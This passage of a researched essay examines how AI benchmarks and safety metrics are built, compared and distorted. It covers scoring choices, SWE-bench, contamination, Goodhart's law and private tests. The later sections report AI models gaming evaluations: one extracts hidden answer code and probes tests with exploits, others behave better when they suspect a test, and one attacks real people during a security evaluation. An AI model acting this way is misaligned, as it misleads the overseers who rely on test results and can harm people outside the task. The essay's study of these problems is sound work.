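- Model B: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.10

Model B gets the better Brier score despite being overconfident because the score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy across language models. An alternative, root mean square calibration error, only compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers. It gives model A a perfect 0 and model B 0.1, and its correlation with accuracy was just 20%.

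Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be invalid, or their designers may have understood the concept in different but legitimate ways. Either way, a buyer cannot assume that "safe" means the same thing in two reports.

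Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the text, so a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. Others mainly test careful reading, because the text contains the answer. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

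Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email, have similar weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models to read records of agents' actions and identify the unsafe ones. Its main metric, F1, combines precision with recall (another name for the true positive rate). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is therefore

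2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though the program cannot distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Wang, Han and colleagues also looked at AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its main score ignores whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different behaviour, but a company could choose to report whichever one made its product look better. They ran each model only once per benchmark and used models from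 2024 and 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence about current products, though the flaw in F1 does not depend on which models were tested.

### What a composite score hides

Safety may involve several distinct abilities, which the single number that buyers and officials often want can hide. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three abilities explained 77%. Some models that were good at refusing harmful requests also refused harmless ones more often. In an average, these tendencies would partly cancel out, giving a middling score that described neither.

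*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile instead. It rates systems on capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency, converting each test result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Each score has a margin of uncertainty, and evaluators mark a dimension "not applicable" rather than zero if they have no suitable test.

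Suppose one product gets 3 on all eight dimensions, while another gets 0 for safety and fairness and 4 for everything else. Both average 3. The second product wins 3.2 to 3 if a buyer counts capability and efficiency double, but loses 2.4 to 3 if the buyer counts safety and fairness double instead. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the winner. Raza and colleagues allow a weighted total for a specific decision, but only if evaluators declare and justify the weights before scoring.

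The scoring also includes vetoes. An agent gets 0 for safety if at least 20% of its actions break a safety rule, regardless of its other results. An agent that asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions can get no more than 1 for oversight. These rules stop a good average from hiding a serious failure, but the thresholds are judgements too, and an agent that breaks a safety rule in 19% of its actions avoids the first veto.

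Each of the eight ratings combines several tests, so its quality depends on theirs. Raza and colleagues use TruthfulQA as their main test of factual accuracy and count it towards safety, although Ren and colleagues found that its scores mostly tracked capability. The framework requires evaluators to check the validity of each test, which might reveal this problem. Raza and colleagues have not yet shown that the profiles predict how systems behave in use.

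### Do laboratory metrics predict effects in use?

A good test score may also be a poor guide to what happens once people start using a product. The hiring assistant could shortlist equal shares of qualified women and men, and recruiters could still interview mostly men. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluating language technology from 1981 to 2024. Researchers had repeatedly found that better scores did not always make systems more useful, and that systems with similar overall scores could behave very differently. Benchmark designers have done little to close this gap, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

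A fair defence of the company's claim is that it covers only what the company tested. It explicitly excludes recruiters' final choices, so it remains true whatever they choose. But this does not help a woman who is always shortlisted and never interviewed.

Laboratory metrics are also much cheaper than studies with real users, and engineers can run them on every version of a product. They are therefore worth keeping if someone periodically checks that they predict what happens outside the laboratory.

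The strongest check is a randomised trial. The company could randomly assign vacancies to recruiters with or without the assistant, then compare the women and men each group hires. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for such studies and distinguishes four kinds of validity. Construct validity still matters, because a trial that measures only how quickly recruiters fill vacancies cannot show whether they treat applicants fairly. Internal validity concerns whether the assistant caused the difference, which might be unclear if recruiters in the comparison group secretly used another chatbot or the vendor updated the product halfway through. External validity concerns whether the result applies to other employers, jobs and versions. Statistical validity concerns whether the trial was large enough to support its conclusion.

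A trial can therefore support a claim about hiring that no benchmark can, but only for the product and setting it covered. It may also take months, and the vendor could release several new versions in that time. A company might run a trial once a year and the shortlisting test before every release. If the trial showed that women were losing out despite a small shortlisting gap, the company would know that the shortlisting test was missing something important.

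## Making results comparable across developers and evaluators

The hiring company can now report a gap of one percentage point between its shortlisting rates for qualified women and qualified men. If a rival reports half a point, its product may be fairer, or the rival may just have tested it differently. The third premise is that common protocols can show which explanation is right.

### Choices that move a score

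Two evaluations can use the same questions and still give the same model different scores. LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, scored 63.7% in one report and 48.8% in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to the evaluators' use of different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and grades its answers. One harness checked which answer letter the model would produce next, while the other compared how likely the model was to produce the full text of each answer. Neither method is obviously wrong, but the choice between them changed the score by about 15 points.

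Grading is harder still when models answer in their own words, because a correct answer can take many forms. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade the answers, and its mistakes affect the score. If the official answer is 41% and one grader accepts "about 40%" while another rejects it, the same response counts as correct in one report and incorrect in the other.

Tools change the task. A model with a web browser can look up a fact that another model has to remember, and it may find the benchmark's answers online. For agents, evaluators also choose a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps track of its work. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the choice of scaffold greatly affected what agents cost to run, without necessarily improving their results.

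Many models can also be set to reason more or less before they answer. More reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost, so a developer that tests its model at the highest setting may report a score for a setting that many customers would not pay for. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, because some hosts compress models to save money.

Scores can also depend on how many attempts, or trials, a model gets at each task. Averaging over more trials gives a steadier estimate without favouring any model, but other ways of combining attempts change what the score means. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its expected average is 60% however many attempts it gets. If evaluators give it five attempts and count a task as solved when at least three succeed, its expected score is 68%. If one success is enough, it is 99%. When OpenAI reported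 majority-vote results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it used 64 attempts per question for its o1 model but only 8 for o3.

An average can also hide inconsistency. One model might solve the same 400 of 500 tasks on every run, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both average 80%, but over five runs the first model solves 80% of the tasks all five times, while the second does so for only about 33%. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft American guidance, draws on more than 500 runs of 14 models to argue that evaluators should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy.

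### SWE-bench Verified

These choices have a combined effect on scores for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, which OpenAI has since retired. Each task gives a model some code and a description of a problem. The model writes a fix, and the harness runs tests to check whether the fix works. For several years, AI companies quoted their scores on this benchmark when they released new models, but they ran it in different ways.

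| Models | Tasks | Other features of the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning switched off |
| o3-mini and later models (OpenAI) | 477 | Average of four trials, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently all 500 | Command line, file tool and submission tool; average of ten trials |

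Anthropic changed its set-up again for Claude Opus 4.6, turning reasoning on and averaging 25 trials, then went back to five trials for Opus 4.7. Comparing successive Claude models would therefore mix the effects of a new model and a new procedure.

Leaving out tasks can by itself change a model's score. A model that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80.0%. If its developer leaves out 23 tasks that the model would have failed, the score rises to 83.9% (400 of 477). If the model would have solved all 23, the score falls to 79.0% (377 of 477). When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% that excluded 23 tasks its infrastructure could not run. Counting those tasks as failures would have reduced the score to 52.1%.

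Chance adds further uncertainty. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points either way. This margin treats the 500 tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks that a model might face. It is too wide for someone who cares only about these 500, because then the only chance variation comes from the model doing better on some runs than on others. NIST separates these two questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), which tests its statistical methods on results from 22 models and three benchmarks.

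A common set of tasks also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 415, a lead of three points. If the companies had used separate samples of 500 tasks, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.8 points, and B's lead could easily be luck. Now suppose they used the same tasks, and B solved 25 that A failed while A solved 10 that B failed. The two models had the same result on the other 465 tasks, so those tasks cannot explain the difference between them. The margin becomes

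1.96 × √(35/500 − 0.03²) / √500 ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points, which is enough to suggest that B is really better at such tasks. Nobody can do this calculation from two headline percentages. It requires the results for each task.

### A common format for results

Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever to collect this kind of information. It consists of a schema (a fixed list of fields for describing a result) and a public database that anyone can contribute to. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats.

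Each record describes one run of an evaluation, in up to five parts:

- who produced the result, where it came from, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer
- which model the evaluator tested and how they accessed it
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are
- the scores, the metric's range and whether higher or lower is better
- optionally, the prompt, answer and score for every item

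The fourth part prevents some simple mistakes in reading scores. For example, 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test, where higher is better. The fifth part would let a reader compare models A and B task by task.

Batzner and colleagues let contributors leave most fields blank because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. They also wrote software that converts the output of three popular harnesses, so evaluators do not have to fill in another form. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) instead proposes a questionnaire with 27 questions, which can capture reasons and judgements that log files do not contain but takes time to complete.

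Every Eval Ever can help readers see why two results are not comparable, though it does not make them comparable. Its database keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records and lists the different harnesses used to produce them. This information can also help researchers track down errors. IBM Research describes how the team reran tests from HELM, a long-running public leaderboard. Most of the new scores matched the official ones, and the team traced the exceptions to faults in the procedure.

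### How much the public record leaves out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used this database to audit what evaluators disclose. They combined it with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then matched different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Their collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, though the paper's abstract and main text give slightly different totals.

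Reuel and colleagues also broke each benchmark into its parts. GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, was its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. Another company might use the same label for a different set of questions. They therefore treated each combination of a model, a benchmark and a precisely identified metric as a separate case, which gave them 50,461 cases.

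They checked whether each case's record contained the minimum information needed to repeat the test. Most tests needed only the temperature and the maximum length of the model's answer, but tests of agents needed more. At least one required field was missing in 96.5% of cases, and the details required for agents were missing every time. Among 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and a third party, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

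These figures describe the records in the database, which may be less complete than the original documents. A company might explain its settings in a separate PDF that nobody transcribed into the database. Reporting would then be better than the 96.5% figure suggests, though readers would still have to search for the information.

Reuel and colleagues then looked for disagreement between reported results. Of the 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2% had results from only one party, so they could not be checked against another party's. In 181 groups, more than one organisation had reported results for the same model and metric, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%).

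The 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the collection, so they don't show that half of all benchmark scores are unreliable. Among all pairs with several reporters, Reuel and colleagues found that a much lower share, 7.2%, diverged by more than 5%. Their threshold also doesn't account for chance, so the difference between two organisations' scores on a small benchmark could exceed it even if both followed the same protocol. The audit gives good evidence that large disagreements occur and that the public record rarely contains enough information to explain them, but it cannot establish how common such disagreements would be if more people repeated one another's tests.

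### What to hold constant

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation based the draft on its experience evaluating advanced models with American AI companies. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends designing protocols to make results comparable across models, reflect real use and control costs. It also recommends publishing margins of error and identifies internet access as an especially consequential choice.

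These aims can conflict. A test that closely resembles one hospital's use of a model may be useless for comparing models elsewhere, and running every model 25 times may cost too much. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and addresses part of this conflict by separating how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them.

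The network's rule is that scoring should always be comparable. Evaluators should use the same criteria and the same grader for every model, because otherwise they may be measuring differences between graders rather than between models. If the grader is a language model, they should check a representative sample of its decisions against human judgement. In the hiring software example, if an auditor counts the top 20 applicants for each job as shortlisted by one product, they must also count the top 20 for the other.

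Test conditions may vary with the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how well a particular prompt works with different models should keep the prompt and settings fixed. One who wants to know what a model can do should adapt them to the model, since it may fail only because the prompt doesn't suit it. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings in this way is called elicitation.

Elicitation can produce false improvements. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for initial experiments, around 70–80% for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators should also record what they changed and why.

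This precaution makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps 125 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for the final score, the margin of error around a score of 80% doubles from 3.5 to 7 percentage points. The network describes its percentages as rules of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks could refine a prompt on a much smaller share of them. With a small benchmark, however, evaluators may have to choose between careful elicitation and a precise result.

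The guidance says little about the difficulties specific to testing agents. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that network members will next focus particularly on agents. Results from agent tests are harder to compare because evaluators can also differ in the tools, scaffolds and time limits they use.

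### Whether identical set-ups are fair

Some evaluators would go further than the network and give every model the same prompt, tools and settings. This prevents a developer from putting far more effort into tuning its own model than a competitor's, and makes the test easier for outsiders to repeat. But developers increasingly train models to work with particular tools, so a common set-up may suit one model better than another.

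Suppose evaluators test two models with two scaffolds and get these results:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 78% |
| Model B | 75% | 72% |

Model B beats model A by five points when both use scaffold X, but loses by six when both use scaffold Y. If each model uses the scaffold that suits it better, A wins by three. All three comparisons are accurate, but even when both models use the same scaffold, the result depends on which scaffold the evaluator chooses.

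The right comparison depends on who needs it. A company that already uses scaffold X and cannot easily replace it should choose model B. A customer buying a complete product that includes a scaffold has more reason to look at each model's best result. A government worried that a model could help someone attack a computer network also needs the best result, since an attacker would try other scaffolds if one worked badly. For a claim about fairness in hiring, the most relevant set-up is usually the default one, because it will process most applications.

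A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to publish two scores, one from a common set-up and one from a set-up that the developer chooses. If a model does well only with its developer's scaffold, the gap between the scores will show this, and buyers can ask whether the product includes that scaffold. Evaluators could also cap the money or time they spend on eliciting each model's best performance, although a fixed budget may still favour the model that the evaluators know better.

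Reporting both a common score and an adapted score takes more work than reporting one, and developers will probably quote the higher one in press releases. But a common score alone would hide a real difference between products, and with only an adapted score, it would be hard to tell whether a model was better or its testers had tried harder.

### When institutions test together

Members of the international network have tried out common protocols in three joint exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In February 2025, a larger group tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 prompts and found that the automated grader's reliability varied.

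The third exercise was about agents. In one part, participants tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two other models as graders. People then reviewed the transcripts, but they could see the graders' verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreement. Their decisions are therefore a weaker check on the automated graders than independent reviews would have been.

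The participants cared more about finding problems with the methods than about the models' scores. Their exercises are good evidence that institutes in different countries can work through a shared protocol and find its faults, but weaker evidence about whether those institutes would get the same score if each ran the finished protocol alone.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which let each company apply one set of tests to both companies' models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run. They warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than its competitor's.

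The scoring method can determine which model ranks higher, so developers and evaluators need to agree on it. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but made more false statements. Which company's models did better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

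Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 25 correctly and gets 5 wrong. Another declines 10, answers 55 correctly and gets 35 wrong. If evaluators count only correct answers, the second model scores 30 points higher. If they also subtract one point for each wrong answer, both models score 20. The first model scores higher with any larger penalty. A common protocol has to specify the penalty, though a tutor and a doctor might reasonably want different ones.

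The simplest way to get comparable results is for one organisation to test every model itself. Suppose a security company runs three AI agents through the same 25 scenarios, each the same number of times, and finds that they cheat in 1%, 4% and 51% of runs.

Since the same company runs all the tests, developers cannot improve their results by leaving out awkward scenarios or choosing a lenient grader. The highest rate, 51%, cannot come from just one or two unusual scenarios, because an agent has to cheat in at least 13 of the 25 to reach it. Small differences are less reliable, because a single scenario can add up to 4 percentage points to an agent's rate, which could account for the whole gap between the two lowest rates.

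Governments can take on the same role. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a 2026 programme in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

But results from different testers may still conflict because they define the same word differently. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Whether searching the web for a hint counts as cheating would then depend on the test's rules. NIST recommends that the designers of each benchmark standardise what agents may and may not do. Otherwise, one organisation could record an agent's behaviour as cheating while another does not record the same behaviour that way.

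## Keeping metrics meaningful as models improve

A metric such as the hiring company's shortlisting gap can lose its meaning over the years, so the fourth premise, that it stays meaningful, may not hold. Scores bunch together at the top of the scale, test questions leak into training data, developers pursue the score for its own sake, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

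### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

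When models score near the top of a test, chance can hide real differences between them. Suppose one model gets 4% of questions of a certain kind wrong and another gets 2% wrong. On a 50-question test, they will average two mistakes and one, and the better model will score higher only about 61% of the time. If they got 40% and 20% wrong, the better model would score higher about 98% of the time.

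A benchmark can also stop measuring progress well before models score 100%, because some of its questions are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, chosen because an older model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features the model had not been asked to build.

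A model that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so the benchmark was close to its practical ceiling even though it appeared to have 19 points left. OpenAI had tried to keep out flawed tasks by having three experts review each candidate task before the benchmark's release.

Saturation limits a test's use for ranking vendors more than its use for checking their claims. If every vendor's gap falls below two points, a buyer can no longer use the test to choose between them, but each vendor's claim is still true and worth checking. When a claim has a threshold, the people who set it may have wanted every vendor to meet it.

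### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it was supposed to work out. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's problems unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It would solve all of that fifth and 60% of the rest, scoring 68%. A weaker model that could solve 40% unaided would score 52% if it had memorised the same answers. Contamination has raised both scores and narrowed the difference between the models from 20 points to 16.

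Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for retiring SWE-bench Verified. The tasks come from public software projects, and many developers train models on code from such projects. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Separately, one task's hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

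GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

The hiring company could contaminate its test by accident. If its engineers trained version 4 on old applications that included the 24,000 in the test, the software could learn which women in the test the recruiters had marked as qualified. The gap would shrink on the test but might stay just as wide for new applicants.

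### Goodhart's law

A developer can also spoil a metric without seeing the test questions. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. The measure was useful because it usually moved with something people cared about. Once people are rewarded for moving the measure, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may move it without changing what they cared about.

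Suppose the hiring software shortlists 84% of qualified men and 79% of qualified women, and the engineers have to reduce the five-point gap to less than two. Improving how the software reads women's applications might take months. They might need only an afternoon to raise the threshold for men until 80% of qualified men are shortlisted. That would cut the gap to one point without helping any women, and if 50,000 qualified men apply each year, 2,000 who would previously have been shortlisted would be rejected. The company could still truthfully say it had met its target. Publishing both rates alongside the gap would at least let outsiders see what had happened.

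*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions that together produce this kind of distortion, even if nobody intends to deceive. The benchmark must weight abilities differently than users do, and developers must discover that working on the benchmark raises scores faster than working on what users need.

Models themselves can game evaluations. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, but noted that prompt wording can affect the rate.

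### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises tests that the British institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

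The effect on a safety score depends on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let a be the share of runs in which it does suspect one, s its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and n its rate in the others. The evaluator observes

a × s + (1 − a) × n

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test cases, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its observed rate of misbehaviour will be about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, its rate there will be about 18%, ten times the published figure. A model that is less able to recognise tests and misbehaves 5% of the time everywhere would look worse on the test but be much safer to use.

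If s and n are equal, the score is accurate however often the model suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance, and criticises Anthropic for publishing figures on awareness without estimating how much it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% does not conflict with AISI's 96%, which comes from different tests and uses a looser criterion, that the model considered the possibility of being tested.

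Evidence on the size of the effect is thin and mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in an environment with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing.

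*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use at OpenAI, when an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made good decisions less often in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured greatly improved its results, while telling it a false purpose for the test made them much worse.

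These findings may fit together, since peralice's extra line hinted at the test's purpose by mentioning behaviour. If so, counting how often a model suspects it is being tested will not be enough, and evaluators also need to know what it thinks the test is for.

AISI has reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model believed that nothing was real. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators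 to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, though Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume that the failure rate in a test matches the failure rate in use.

No one has a dependable way to keep metrics meaningful as models improve. In an international statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that researchers still need to develop evaluations that work even when a model can recognise a test. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real use directly, but only a company with access to usage records can do this.

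### Private and blind tests

Keeping test questions secret defends against contamination and makes it harder for developers to tune a product to particular questions. But a secret test can still become saturated, and a model may still recognise it as a test. It is also harder to correct, because independent engineers cannot look for faulty tasks as they can in a public benchmark.

Testing models on unseen data requires an organisation to hold that data, and NIST has taken on this role. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), the testing programme mentioned earlier. Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers can submit models. NIST (2026) applies the same metrics to all the models and plans to publish the scores with measures of their uncertainty.

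AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so a company that wants to support a claim about fairness will not yet find much there. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but has set no dates for the later phases because they depend on its capacity and on who takes part. It also warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to take part.

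Still, the basic arrangement would work for testing the hiring company's claim. A regulator could collect recent applications from employers, have a panel mark them, and run every vendor's software on them without showing any vendor the data. Each vendor would learn its gap but have little chance to train on the test.

### When private questions make things worse

Dave and colleagues found in a computer simulation that secret tests do not always help. The simulation has six model developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media, and 51 groups of consumers with different needs. In the main runs, language models control the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules control the media and the consumers. Over 40 rounds, each representing a month, developers decide where to invest, the evaluator publishes scores, and consumers choose products based partly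 on those scores.

Every developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score and a user's satisfaction are both weighted averages of these abilities, but the weights for satisfaction reflect the user's needs. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a model's benchmark score and its users' satisfaction, giving most weight to users whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests. A positive gap means that the score is higher than users' satisfaction.

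They compared a world where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them and widened it on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three in all ten runs. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

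The weights explain this pattern, because Dave and colleagues assume that private questions test a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge, and a public clinical test gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%. The model's score is 60.5. If the private questions weight the two equally, the score rises to 65, although the model is the same and the doctors who use it are no more satisfied. Developers in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so a shift towards reasoning raised their models' scores. When the researchers kept the weights identical and changed only whether the questions were secret, the consistent pattern disappeared.

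The results are hypotheses about real markets and do not predict what any of them will do. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and defined satisfaction by a formula, without asking any users. They also did not test whether any real benchmark's private questions differ from its public ones in this way. An evaluator who holds both kinds of question could easily check this by running the same models on each and seeing whether models strong in reasoning gain more than the rest.

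### Replacing a test without losing the thread

Evaluators can also replace questions before they become uninformative, much as Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, periodically revises its tests. At a minimum, they should label each version of the test and print the label beside every score. Otherwise readers will compare scores that mean quite different things, as they might with the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

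A new benchmark may also be worse than it looks. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, while others rejected correct ones. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

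Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams, can connect an old test to its replacement. In its simplest form, every test taker has an ability θ, every question has a difficulty b, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In the Rasch model, a test taker whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of getting it right. More generally, θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so an AI model's score shows how far its ability is above or below the difficulty of the questions.

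Suppose all the questions within a test are equally hard. Model A scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Its ability is 2.20 units above the difficulty of the old questions and 0.85 units below that of the new ones, so the new questions are 3.05 units harder. Model B takes only the new test and scores 60%, which puts its ability 0.41 units above the difficulty of the new questions and therefore 3.46 above that of the old ones. Its expected score on the old test is about 97%. An evaluator can therefore compare B with a model from years ago that took only the old test.

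In practice, analysts estimate a separate difficulty for each question and use many models, or a set of shared questions, to link the old and new questions. Contamination distorts this link. If A had memorised some of the old answers and would have scored only 80% without them, the new questions would actually be only 2.23 units harder. The error would misplace every model on the linked scale relative to the older ones, including models that had never seen a leaked question.

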